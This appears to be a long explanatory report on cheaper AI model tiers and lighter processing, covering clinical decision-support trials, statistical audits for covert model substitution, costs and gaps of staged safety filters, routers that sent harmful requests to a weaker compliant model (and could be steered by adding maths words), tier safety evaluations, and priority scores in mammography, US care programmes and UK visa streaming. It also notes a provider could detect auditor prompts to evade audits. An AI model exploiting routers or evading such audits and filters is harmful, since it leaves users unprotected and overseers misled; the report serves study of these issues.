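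Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the notes as the clinician types. It shows a green tick if it detects no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge for a serious one. It ran on GPT-4o, partly because that model was fast. Penda found that late advice was harder to act on because clinicians had often already explained the next steps to the patient. A slower reasoning model might therefore have helped less, even if its advice was better.

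Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at each clinic. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and 108 doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22–41% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 1–19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% |
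| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% |

The share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. These gains came only after Penda started coaching its clinicians and showing them how often they left red warnings unresolved. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4%, which was not statistically significant.

Fewer errors didn't clearly lead to healthier patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients reached in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and chose the doctors who rated the notes. Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

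A later trial at Penda, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested health outcomes more rigorously. It randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more.

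Agweyu and colleagues did find better notes again, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. The model cost 4 cents per patient, less than the clinics saved on antibiotics. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a June announcement from NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the research centres involved, mentioned the unchanged outcomes in its text but not in its headline.

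Feedback from a language model may improve a health worker's notes without improving care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics write a care plan, read feedback from a language model, and revise the plan. A doctor then examined the same patient and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and academic doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, as did the researchers when they checked the plans against laboratory tests.

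This weakens the evidence for the error reductions that Korom and colleagues reported, because their raters also saw only notes. A model can make a record more complete and consistent even when it lacks information the clinician failed to ask for. But the two results don't contradict each other, because the Nigerian health workers had less training than Penda's clinicians and the tools were different.

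AI advice can also make care worse than it would be without AI. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics where the AI gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits, and clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

These studies suggest that an inexpensive model can be worth having where doctors are scarce, mostly for better records and perhaps for slightly better care. They don't show what patients lose when a clinic uses it instead of a stronger model, because no group had a stronger one. They can inform a clinic that is adding AI for the first time, but an insurer that is replacing a strong model with a cheap one to save money needs a study that compares the two.

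### One answer and nothing to compare it with

A chatbot user sees only one answer. The person who got Luna's reply about lithium would need either Sol's reply or enough medical knowledge to notice that Luna left out a question about symptoms, which Sol would have asked. People usually ask because they lack that knowledge, and they can't rely on fluency to judge the answer, since a cheap model can be wrong and still write as fluently as a strong model that is right.

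Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to quality. The Nigerian health workers overwhelmingly found the model's feedback helpful, though the doctors who saw the same patients found little benefit. The health workers followed about a third of its recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. At Penda, every clinician who answered the survey said AI Consult improved their care, but more than a third of those with the tool didn't respond.

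Experience doesn't help much either, because the differences are too small for one person to notice from, say, a few health questions a year. Suppose Sol makes a factual error in 5% of answers and Luna in 6%, the same relative gap as on OpenAI's medical, legal and financial prompts. Someone would have to check about 8,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance. If Luna's error rate were 75% higher than Sol's, as on OpenAI's other prompts, they would still need about 700 from each. OpenAI can run comparisons of this size.

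### Tests for a secret switch

ChatGPT's free users can at least look up which model they get. Customers who pay for a named model through an API, which lets their software send it requests, have to trust the provider to run that model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for a provider covertly running a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. Customers see only the text they get back, so any test for substitution has to rely on that text.

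Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two piles of answers to the same prompts, one from the API and one from a trusted copy of the model. A model gives varied answers to the same prompt, so no single answer proves anything. But if both piles come from the same model, answers from different piles should resemble each other as much as answers from the same pile do. The test measures

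distance = similarity within pile A + similarity within pile B − 2 × similarity between the piles.

The researchers measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. If answers from the same pile match at 12 positions on average and answers from different piles match at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both piles came from the same model, the distance would be about 0. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, an auditor can shuffle the answers into two random piles many times and count how often the distance is at least 6.

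Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as compressing the model to make it cheaper to run, using about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024, they tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from the original model's. Each audit cost less than $1. A watermark or a badly implemented setting can also change the text, so the results don't prove that the 11 providers were cheating. A different model also isn't always a worse one.

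The test usually detected a swap between models more easily than compression. It almost always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but it did worse on swaps within the Llama family, which would tempt a provider trying to cut costs. It detected a switch between the large and small versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

A provider can also make detection harder by switching only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), an October paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each answer from the API would be if that model had written it:

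z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

Honest providers use different settings, which can make all their answers somewhat more or less surprising. The method adjusts for this shift across the whole batch, then counts the answers whose z-score is still above 3. Too many such answers suggest that another model wrote some of the batch.

The researchers simulated a provider that sent 10% of 200 requests to a substitute model. In their four main tests, the method caught the switching 33%, 69%, 89% and 100% of the time. Two older methods never caught it in the two settings where the researchers tried them. One was from Gao and colleagues, and the other was a 2025 test that compares each answer with about 100 from a local copy (*DiFR*, 2025). False alarms stayed below 7% for all 26 honest services. But *API-TAIL* missed every switch at the 10% rate, even with 400 requests,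 when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, run on its developer's own platform with default settings.

Ordinary users could afford an audit, which takes less than 16 cents in API fees and a few minutes on a powerful chip, but they would need a copy of the advertised model. Anyone can download Llama or Qwen, but not Sol or Luna. Gao and colleagues' test can instead compare a service's answers with its earlier ones, but someone must have collected those before the switch, and a difference would show only that something had changed. In a chat app, hidden instructions and memories of past conversations also alter the text, and the user can't turn all of them off.

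A successful test on a batch of answers can show that a provider switches one request in ten to a weaker model, but not whether a particular question, such as one about lithium, was switched. A provider could also learn to recognise auditors' prompts and send only those to the advertised model.

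## Do cheaper models come with weaker safety checks?

Unlike a swapped model, a missing safety check usually leaves no trace in the text a model writes, because most conversations never need the check and look the same without it. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what companies publish about their own safeguards.

Companies protect people in three ways. They train a model to refuse harmful requests and to respond carefully to people in danger. They run filters, separate programs that read messages and block or redirect some of them. And they pay staff to review some cases.

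Safety training is mostly a one-off cost for each model, so a company saves little per answer by leaving it out of a cheap model, but a filter costs money every time it runs. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a small model for sorting and routing text, with prices from $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-6 Luna. At that price, a filter that read a 1,000-token conversation and a 400-token answer, then wrote a ten-token verdict, would cost about 0.015 cents.

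The filter costs about 2% as much as a quick answer from Sol but almost half as much as one from Luna. It does the same work in both cases, but an operator trying to cut costs has much more reason to drop it from the cheap tier. Human review costs far more than a quick answer from either model. A reviewer who earns $30 an hour and spends three minutes on a case costs $1.50, as much as 5,000 quick answers from Luna.

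### A cheap screen before a costlier check

Operators often filter in stages to save money. A cheap screen reads everything, and a more careful check reads only what the screen flags. The average cost per message is

cost of screen + share flagged × cost of careful check.

Suppose the careful check uses Sol to read the same 1,400 tokens and write 500 tokens of reasoning. That check would cost 0.78 cents, or 26 times as much as Luna's answer. If the screen flags 1% of messages, the two stages together cost an average of about 0.022 cents per message.

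OpenAI used this design for all three GPT-5.6 models. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. If it does, a model trained to reason about the safety rules decides whether to block the answer. Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review, and humans review a few of them. On a deliberately difficult test set, the combined system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

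The careful check runs only on messages that the screen flags, so it can't catch anything the screen misses. If the screen catches 95% of dangerous messages and the careful check catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. An operator can cut its costs by making the screen flag fewer messages, but the system will then miss more people.

The pressure to flag fewer people is much stronger when a human checks the flagged messages. In a made-up example, 1,000 out of a million messages come from people in danger. One screen catches 950 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages. A stricter screen catches 700 and wrongly flags 0.1%, so it passes on 9,241 fewer messages but misses 250 more people. If the careful check costs 0.78 cents per message, the stricter screen saves the operator only $72. If a human does the checking at $1.50 per message, it saves almost $14,000.

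OpenAI's two-stage system also exists mainly to protect other people from dangerous users. It does not protect the user who took ibuprofen with lithium, because that user is not a danger to anyone else.

### Where routers send harmful requests

A router can weaken protection by sending harmful requests to the model that is worse at refusing them, even if no one removes a filter. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) tested this in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* with three research routers from the RouteLLM project and two commercial routers from Amazon, one that chooses between Meta's models and one that chooses between Anthropic's. They gave each router several types of request and counted how many went to the stronger model. Their code and arithmetic questions were easy enough for the weaker model to answer just as well.

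| Router | Simple code | Simple arithmetic | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research: matrix factorisation | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Research: BERT classifier | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Research: language model | 92% | 100% | 48% |
| Amazon, Meta models | 32% | 70% | 69% |
| Amazon, Anthropic models | 30% | 64% | 10% |

Two of the three research routers sent arithmetic like 61 times 18 to the strong model and requests for help with crimes to the cheaper one. The third split harmful requests about evenly between the two models. The commercial routers differed sharply from each other, and the one for Meta's models sent most harmful requests to the stronger model, so the pattern isn't universal.

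For the research routers, Kassem and colleagues also checked how the models responded to such requests. GPT-4o, the strong model, refused all the requests that contained no attempt to get around safeguards, while Mistral 7B, the weak model, answered all of them. With the first router in the table, about 96% of these harmful requests would have received an answer, compared with none if GPT-4o had handled everything.

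The likely cause is that the routers were trained to estimate the chance that the strong model's answer will win, using about 80,000 votes by people and 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. If both models refuse a harmful request, the strong model has no advantage. If the strong model refuses and the weak one helps, the person who asked may well vote for the weak model's answer. Neither outcome trains the router to treat a refusal as the better answer. Kassem and colleagues found support for this explanation: 45 of the 48 harmful requests sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in the router's training data.

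Routing also seemed to depend more on a request's topic than on its difficulty. When the researchers added mathematical or coding words to requests about other subjects, an average of 98% of the routing decisions switched to the strong model. A message like "i don't see the point any more" contains no such words, so a router of this kind is less likely to send it to the strong model.

These models are several generations old, and the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral 7B was unusually wide. Kassem and colleagues did not report how often the models behind Amazon's two routers complied with harmful requests, so the study shows that assignment was unequal for those routers but not whether the results were.

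### Moving distressed users to a stronger model

OpenAI took the opposite approach on September 2, 2025, when *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's tests had found that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. The hospital could use this kind of fixed rule for lithium, because it ranks a message by its stakes, regardless of how easy the message looks.

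OpenAI was testing the system by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT switched models temporarily, message by message. The switch could therefore end as soon as a message looked harmless, even if the person was still in danger. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but The Decoder reported that it didn't notify users when it switched.

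Many users disliked this. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying customers who accused OpenAI of secretly moving them to inferior models, and quotes one who complained of "silent overrides". Complaints are a poor measure of whether the switch helped people in danger, because a model that follows safety rules more closely can feel worse to someone who wanted a warm conversation.

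OpenAI's announcement didn't limit the switch to any plan. Free users lost it in December 2025, along with the rest of the router. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI describing the change as "removing automatic model switching for reasoning", a phrase that doesn't indicate the change also affected people in distress.

By then, OpenAI had improved how its models themselves responded to distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the versions of GPT-5 from August 15 and October 3, 2025, on difficult prompts. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93% for prompts about mental health, from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot), and from 87% to 93% for intent to self-harm.

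Training of this kind can replace much of the routing. Suppose the ordinary model answers 27% of distressed users acceptably and a safer model answers 95%. A detector that moves 80% of these users to the safer model would raise the total to about 81%. Training the ordinary model to reach 93% does better because it also helps the users the detector misses. Free users now have only one of these two protections, which work best together.

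Today, a free user in distress stays on Luna. OpenAI's help page lists training, real-time checks and monitoring as safeguards for GPT-5.6, but it names only biology and cybersecurity as topics for extra checks. Users OpenAI believes are under 18 get more protections, including limits on sensitive content, reminders to take a break and tools for parents. For adults, the main documented protection is Luna's training.

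### Luna and Sol on the same safety tests

OpenAI tested that training in August, when GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant as the free model. The figures below are the percentages of replies that broke none of OpenAI's rules. The researchers used deliberately hard prompts, turned off the outside filters, and chose the lowest reasoning setting.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | Luna, August | Sol, August |
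|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, final reply only | 93.7 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| Self-harm, long simulated conversation | 96.7 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| Mental health, long simulated conversation | 99.1 | 97.7 | 98.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 96.7 | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| Help with nonviolent wrongdoing | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Self-harm, users under 18 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods, under 18 | 72.5 | 85.7 | 86.5 |

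Luna and Sol score within about one percentage point of each other on every row. Luna did slightly better in the long conversations about self-harm. OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations each test used, so differences this small may be due to chance. On this evidence, free users don't get a model with clearly weaker safety training.

The change from the previous model was larger than the gap between tiers. In long conversations about self-harm, 3.3% of replies from the previous model, GPT-5.5 Instant, broke the rules, compared with 8.9% of Luna's and 9.9% of Sol's. OpenAI called Sol's decline statistically significant, but said it had seen no such increase in rule-breaking replies in live experiments and would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users in this test pushed the models towards bad answers, so the percentages don't show how often real users receive them. Comparing only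 the protection given to free and paying users would have missed that both tiers did worse than the previous model.

Results on refusals were also close. In OpenAI's July tests, Luna and Sol each answered 98.9% of harmless biology questions, and each avoided unsafe answers to the most dangerous biology questions about 94–95% of the time. In the August cybersecurity tests, Sol did better on prompts from real use (99.9% against 97.4%), while Luna did better on artificial prompts (99.7% against 98.2%).

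A reply passes these tests if it breaks no rule. A distressed person might get a safe but useless reply from one model and a thoughtful one from the other, and both replies would pass. The tests also don't cover medical mistakes, such as omitting a warning about lithium.

Stronger models don't always have better safety training. Anthropic reported that its top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with its concerns by changing the instructions the models receive in the claude.ai app. That fix applies only in the app, so a hospital that builds a helpline on the same model would have to include something similar in its own instructions.

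Instructions cost money too, because the model processes them with every request. At Luna's price, before any discount for stored text, 500 extra tokens of instructions cost 0.005 cents, a sixth of the cost of a quick answer.

### Safety checks in other languages

OpenAI gives one figure for each of these safety categories, with no breakdown by language. A model that does well in English could do badly in Urdu with little effect on the average if few of the test conversations were in Urdu.

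There are good reasons to suspect that safety screens work less well in languages other than English. The predictors that Paganelli and colleagues trained on English mathematics problems were less accurate in other languages. Like those predictors, a safety screen estimates a probability, so one trained mostly on English could miss a dangerous message in Swahili but flag an equally dangerous one in English. This is an analogy from mathematics problems, not a test of any company's safety filters.

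Cost could explain part of such a gap. Text in many less common languages splits into more tokens, so the same screen costs more to run on it, and collecting and labeling examples of how people express distress in each language also costs money. But Paganelli and colleagues reduced the error by spreading the same number of training examples across languages. If the same is true of safety screens, a company could fix much of the problem without a larger training set. Any remaining gap would then reflect what the company chose to measure more than what it could afford.

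### Lighter filters for weaker models

Companies do give some cheaper models lighter filters, and they have a reason other than saving money. The harm that a filter prevents is roughly

number of dangerous requests × share the filter catches × harm that an answer would do.

A model that can't write a working cyberattack does little harm when it tries. A strict filter on that model would therefore prevent less harm than the same filter on a more capable model, but it would block about as many innocent users, such as students of computer security.

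Anthropic applied this reasoning to Claude Sonnet 5, its mid-priced model. Sonnet 5 was much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those on two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Opus 5 was stronger, and Anthropic gave it the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that all Opus 5 users could search source code for vulnerabilities.

Safeguards get stricter as cheaper models improve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*, reports that the September model was the first Sonnet with cyber safeguards that Anthropic had reserved for its best models. It also beat the company's flagship on a coding test. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, is better at finding vulnerabilities than earlier versions, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. By the same reasoning,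 it needs stronger safeguards than a less capable Haiku would.

Those safeguards would make up a larger share of the total cost of a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) reports that the model costs around 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5. If the price of a filter stayed the same, a filter that added 10% to the cost of running Haiku 4.5 would add about 40% to the cost of running Haiku 5.5.

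Stricter filters can make a model less useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the model's filters trigger more often than those on Opus 5 and will block some harmless requests. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters on biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI lets users retry requests on a less capable model because Sol's cyber safeguards can interfere with legitimate work. A security student whose question is blocked may get more help from the cheaper model.

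OpenAI also left one filter off Luna, its cheapest model. Sol and Terra have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests a harmful answer, the system pauses the text and runs a separate check before continuing. Luna still has the ordinary two-stage system. OpenAI attributes such differences to what each model can do, although it rates all three as "High" for both biological and cyber risk. Its August tests somewhat support this distinction, since Sol succeeded in 83% of the simulated attack scenarios it ran and Luna in 62%.

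This argument works for misuse, because a weaker model gives a criminal less help, but not for people in danger. Someone who is suicidal needs a careful reply just as much from Luna as from Sol, and a wrong answer about lithium is as dangerous from a weak model as from a strong one. If anything, a model that makes more mistakes needs more checking in these cases.

No one has shown that an AI company cuts safety checks because a user pays less. The missing classifiers on GPT-5.6 Luna come closest, since free users got Luna and paying users got Sol. But the documented reason is the model's capability, and those classifiers cover hacking and biological or chemical weapons. The loss of distress routing was tied more directly to the price plan, though OpenAI didn't say it meant to reduce protection.

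Outsiders would find it hard to test whether safety checks differ by plan. They could send the same messages from a free account and a paid one, but the answers would come from different models, because paying users can't select Luna in ordinary chats. If the paid account got a more careful reply, the tester couldn't tell whether the model or the filters around it were the reason.

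## When does a priority score pick the right cases for lighter processing?

A health service can assign patients to a tier at random and follow what happens to them, which outsiders can't do with ChatGPT users. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. An AI risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. Most went to one radiologist, and screening still found more cancers than the standard method.

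Sorting by score worked much less well in an American programme for very ill patients and in the British visa system. Both scores ranked people by something other than what the operator wanted to know.

### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, since one may catch what the other misses. Half the women in the MASAI trial got this double reading. For the other half, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the mammograms with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

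*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scored mammograms went to one radiologist each. That makes about 110 readings per 100 women, 45% fewer than the 200 needed with double reading, which is consistent with the 44% cut in reading workload in the trial's interim results.

The risk was that a lone radiologist would miss more cancers. To test this, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the counts.

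| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was statistically significantly higher with AI (338 of 420) than without it (262 of 355). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was the same in both groups.

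The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this could easily be chance, since the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had set a limit of 20% higher, so the AI method passed narrowly. ecancer presents the 12% as a reduction that AI caused, which the data don't establish.

The gain in sensitivity came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 76 more of these but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, so without AI many of the extra ones would probably have stayed undetected throughout the follow-up. Finding them early may save lives, but it may also mean treating some tumours that would never have caused trouble, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell.

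Sensitivity was higher in the AI group across age groups and levels of breast density. It was also higher for invasive cancers, which have spread into the surrounding tissue, but not for in-situ cancers, which haven't. The AI group had fewer of the more worrying kinds of interval cancer. For example, it had 43 of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the other group. However, the researchers reported these counts only descriptively.

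MASAI tested two changes at once. Women with low scores had one radiologist instead of two, but that radiologist had software that marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore supports making both changes together, but it doesn't show that removing a radiologist is harmless by itself. Two radiologists with the same software might have found more cancers, at a much higher cost.

### A score that predicted bills

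Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use scores from commercial software to decide who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients.

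The software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race, to predict how much the patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

Spending was a proxy for illness, which is harder to measure. It seemed reasonable because sick people usually need more care, which costs money, and the programme was partly meant to save money. But spending reflects the care patients get, and people with the same illnesses don't all get the same care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had fewer specialist visits and less hospital surgery, but higher costs for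 emergency care and dialysis. The researchers suggest several causes, such as transport, jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $21,000 next year. The other can't get time off work for appointments and will cost $19,200. With a $20,000 cutoff, even software that predicts both bills perfectly will select only the first patient. The hospital then treats the second patient's lower score as a sign of lower need, although it reflects care the patient didn't get.

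Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The usual test of accuracy showed almost no disparity, because patients with the same score had similar later costs regardless of race. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without using race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

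| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the score's target from cost to illness almost doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending.

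A larger and more famous figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced the healthier White patients just above the original score's cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This measures how far the ranking was from one based on illness. A hospital would not get the same rise by retraining the software, because the simulation used information about patients' health that a score has to predict.

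Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. An operator that relies on people to catch a score's mistakes should check whether those people catch them.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost. With the original target, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new target reduced that gap by 84%, to 7,758.

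The study is strong evidence that patients were assigned unequally, but it didn't measure what happened to those who missed out. The harm to them depends on how much the programme would have helped, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes are widely considered effective.

### Red, amber and green visa applications

From 2015, the Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, sorted visa applications with a "streaming tool". Bolt, then the independent inspector of the country's immigration system, describes the tool in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017). It used a series of yes/no questions to grade each application green, amber or red for low, medium or high risk. An official made the final decision.

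The grade determined how much time the official had. In the Croydon office, the daily target for visitor visa applications was 75 decisions on green, 35 on amber or 25 on red. In a 7.5-hour day, this allows about 6, 13 or 18 minutes per application.

| Grade | Applications, January and February 2017 | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% |

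A second radiologist is there to help the patient, but officials who look harder at a visa application are mostly looking for reasons to refuse it, so most applicants would have preferred the lighter processing.

The grades also affected which decisions managers checked. An official needed a manager's agreement to approve a red application or refuse a green one, but the grade did not prompt a check on decisions that matched it. Refusing a red applicant was therefore less work than approving one, even when the applicant qualified. Bolt warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits one's expectations.

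The gap in approval rates doesn't prove that this happened, because an accurate tool would also produce a large gap. The Home Office could have tested for it by giving some officials the same applications without the grades. Bolt's findings are mixed. Almost half of red applications succeeded, so officials weren't simply following the grade, but managers appeared to use it to justify decisions that inspectors disputed. EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency* quotes a later inspection, after which Bolt was confident that officials didn't refuse red applications automatically, but found it "less clear" that they assessed every green one on its merits. By then, Croydon was approving 99.5% of green applications.

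### The alleged feedback loop

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court in 2020 with the help of Foxglove, a legal campaign group. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and created a feedback loop. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains the alleged loop. The Home Office kept a list of nationalities it considered riskier. A nationality could get onto the list through a high number of "adverse events", which included refused visas as well as overstaying and illegal work. Being on the list made a red grade more likely, red applications were refused more often, and those refusals counted towards keeping the nationality on the list.

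Such a loop can arise even if every refusal is correct. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 100 from each don't qualify. Officials spend 18 minutes on each applicant from the first country and find 90 of the unqualified ones. They spend 6 minutes on each applicant from the second and find 40. In the records, the first country now looks more than twice as risky, although applicants from both were equally likely to qualify. If suspicion also leads officials to refuse 60 qualified people from the first country, the gap grows to 150 refusals against 40. The 60 unqualified people admitted from the second country might later overstay and count against it, but only if the Home Office noticed.

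The strength of the loop in practice is unknown because the Home Office never published the list or its method. According to UK Human Rights Blog, a listed nationality led automatically to a red grade, but the Home Office said that it combined the list with other criteria, including intelligence about particular types of application.

The Home Office conceded that nationality was one of the factors. It had ministerial authorisation to examine some nationalities more rigorously, which equality law allows. It denied that the tool was discriminatory, but agreed to stop using it from August 7, 2020 and redesign the process. According to a letter quoted in Computer Weekly's *Home Office drops ‘racist’ visa algorithm* (2020), this didn't mean that it accepted the charity's allegations, and one reason for acting then was the low number of applications during the pandemic. The Home Office also promised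 to assess how any new system would affect equality and data protection.

Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), from the barristers who acted for the charity, calls the case the first known successful challenge to an algorithmic decision system. The challenge got the tool withdrawn, but no court ruled on whether the tool was unlawful or whether the loop existed. The Home Office said that in the interim it would sort applications by personal attributes other than nationality. The replacement appeared to comply with equality law when inspectors examined it in the winter of 2022–23, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of visit visa operations*.

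### Errors that nobody counts

Light processing saves money because nobody looks closely at the case, so nobody notices when the decision is wrong. It also usually leaves no record of whether the priority score was right, as a careful review would.

Operators often use complaints and appeals to fill this gap. Suppose an insurer's score sends 100,000 claims to quick automated handling, and 2% of the decisions are wrong. Half of the claims come from group A and half from group B. People in group A appeal 20% of the wrong decisions they receive, while people in group B appeal only 10%, perhaps because the forms are not in group B's first language. All of these appeals succeed.

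| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handled quickly | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 (2%) | 1,000 (2%) |
| Wrong decisions that the insurer counts | 200 (0.4%) | 100 (0.2%) |
| Wrong decisions that nobody counts | 800 | 900 |

The insurer sees an error rate of 0.3% instead of 2%. It also seems to serve group B twice as well as group A, although it makes the same number of mistakes in both. The error rate in group B could double to 4% before the two groups looked equal. Collecting more claims wouldn't help, because it would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

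Using these error counts to allocate careful reviews can make things worse. Suppose the insurer carefully reviews 10,000 of these claims the following year and divides the reviews in proportion to the errors it has counted in each group. Group A gets about 6,667 reviews and group B about 3,333. If reviewers pick claims at random within each group and correct every error they find, they correct 133 errors in group A and 67 in group B. After appeals, about 693 people in group A and 840 in group B still have a wrong decision.

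The insurer's records still seem to justify the division. They contain about 307 errors from group A and 160 from group B, counting both reviews and appeals. Extra checking finds more errors in any group, so group A continues to look like the group that needs it. If the insurer trained a new score on these records, the score would learn to rate group B's claims as safer. Each uncounted mistake would enter the training data as a correct decision.

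The same thing can happen when a cascade accepts an answer because the cheap model is confident, since nobody checks those answers. Appeals are even less useful for catching mistakes in a person's favour, because an applicant who gets a visa by mistake will not appeal. The Home Office's checks were also weakest for approved green applications, which made up most of the total.

Bolt's inspectors read 99 refusals of visitor visas from January 2017 and disputed 16. The Home Office reversed 6 and agreed to reassess another 7. Bolt doesn't give the grades of these applications, so the streaming tool may not have caused the mistakes. Without the inspection, though, they would probably have gone unnoticed. One official had never received feedback and took that to mean that every decision had been right.

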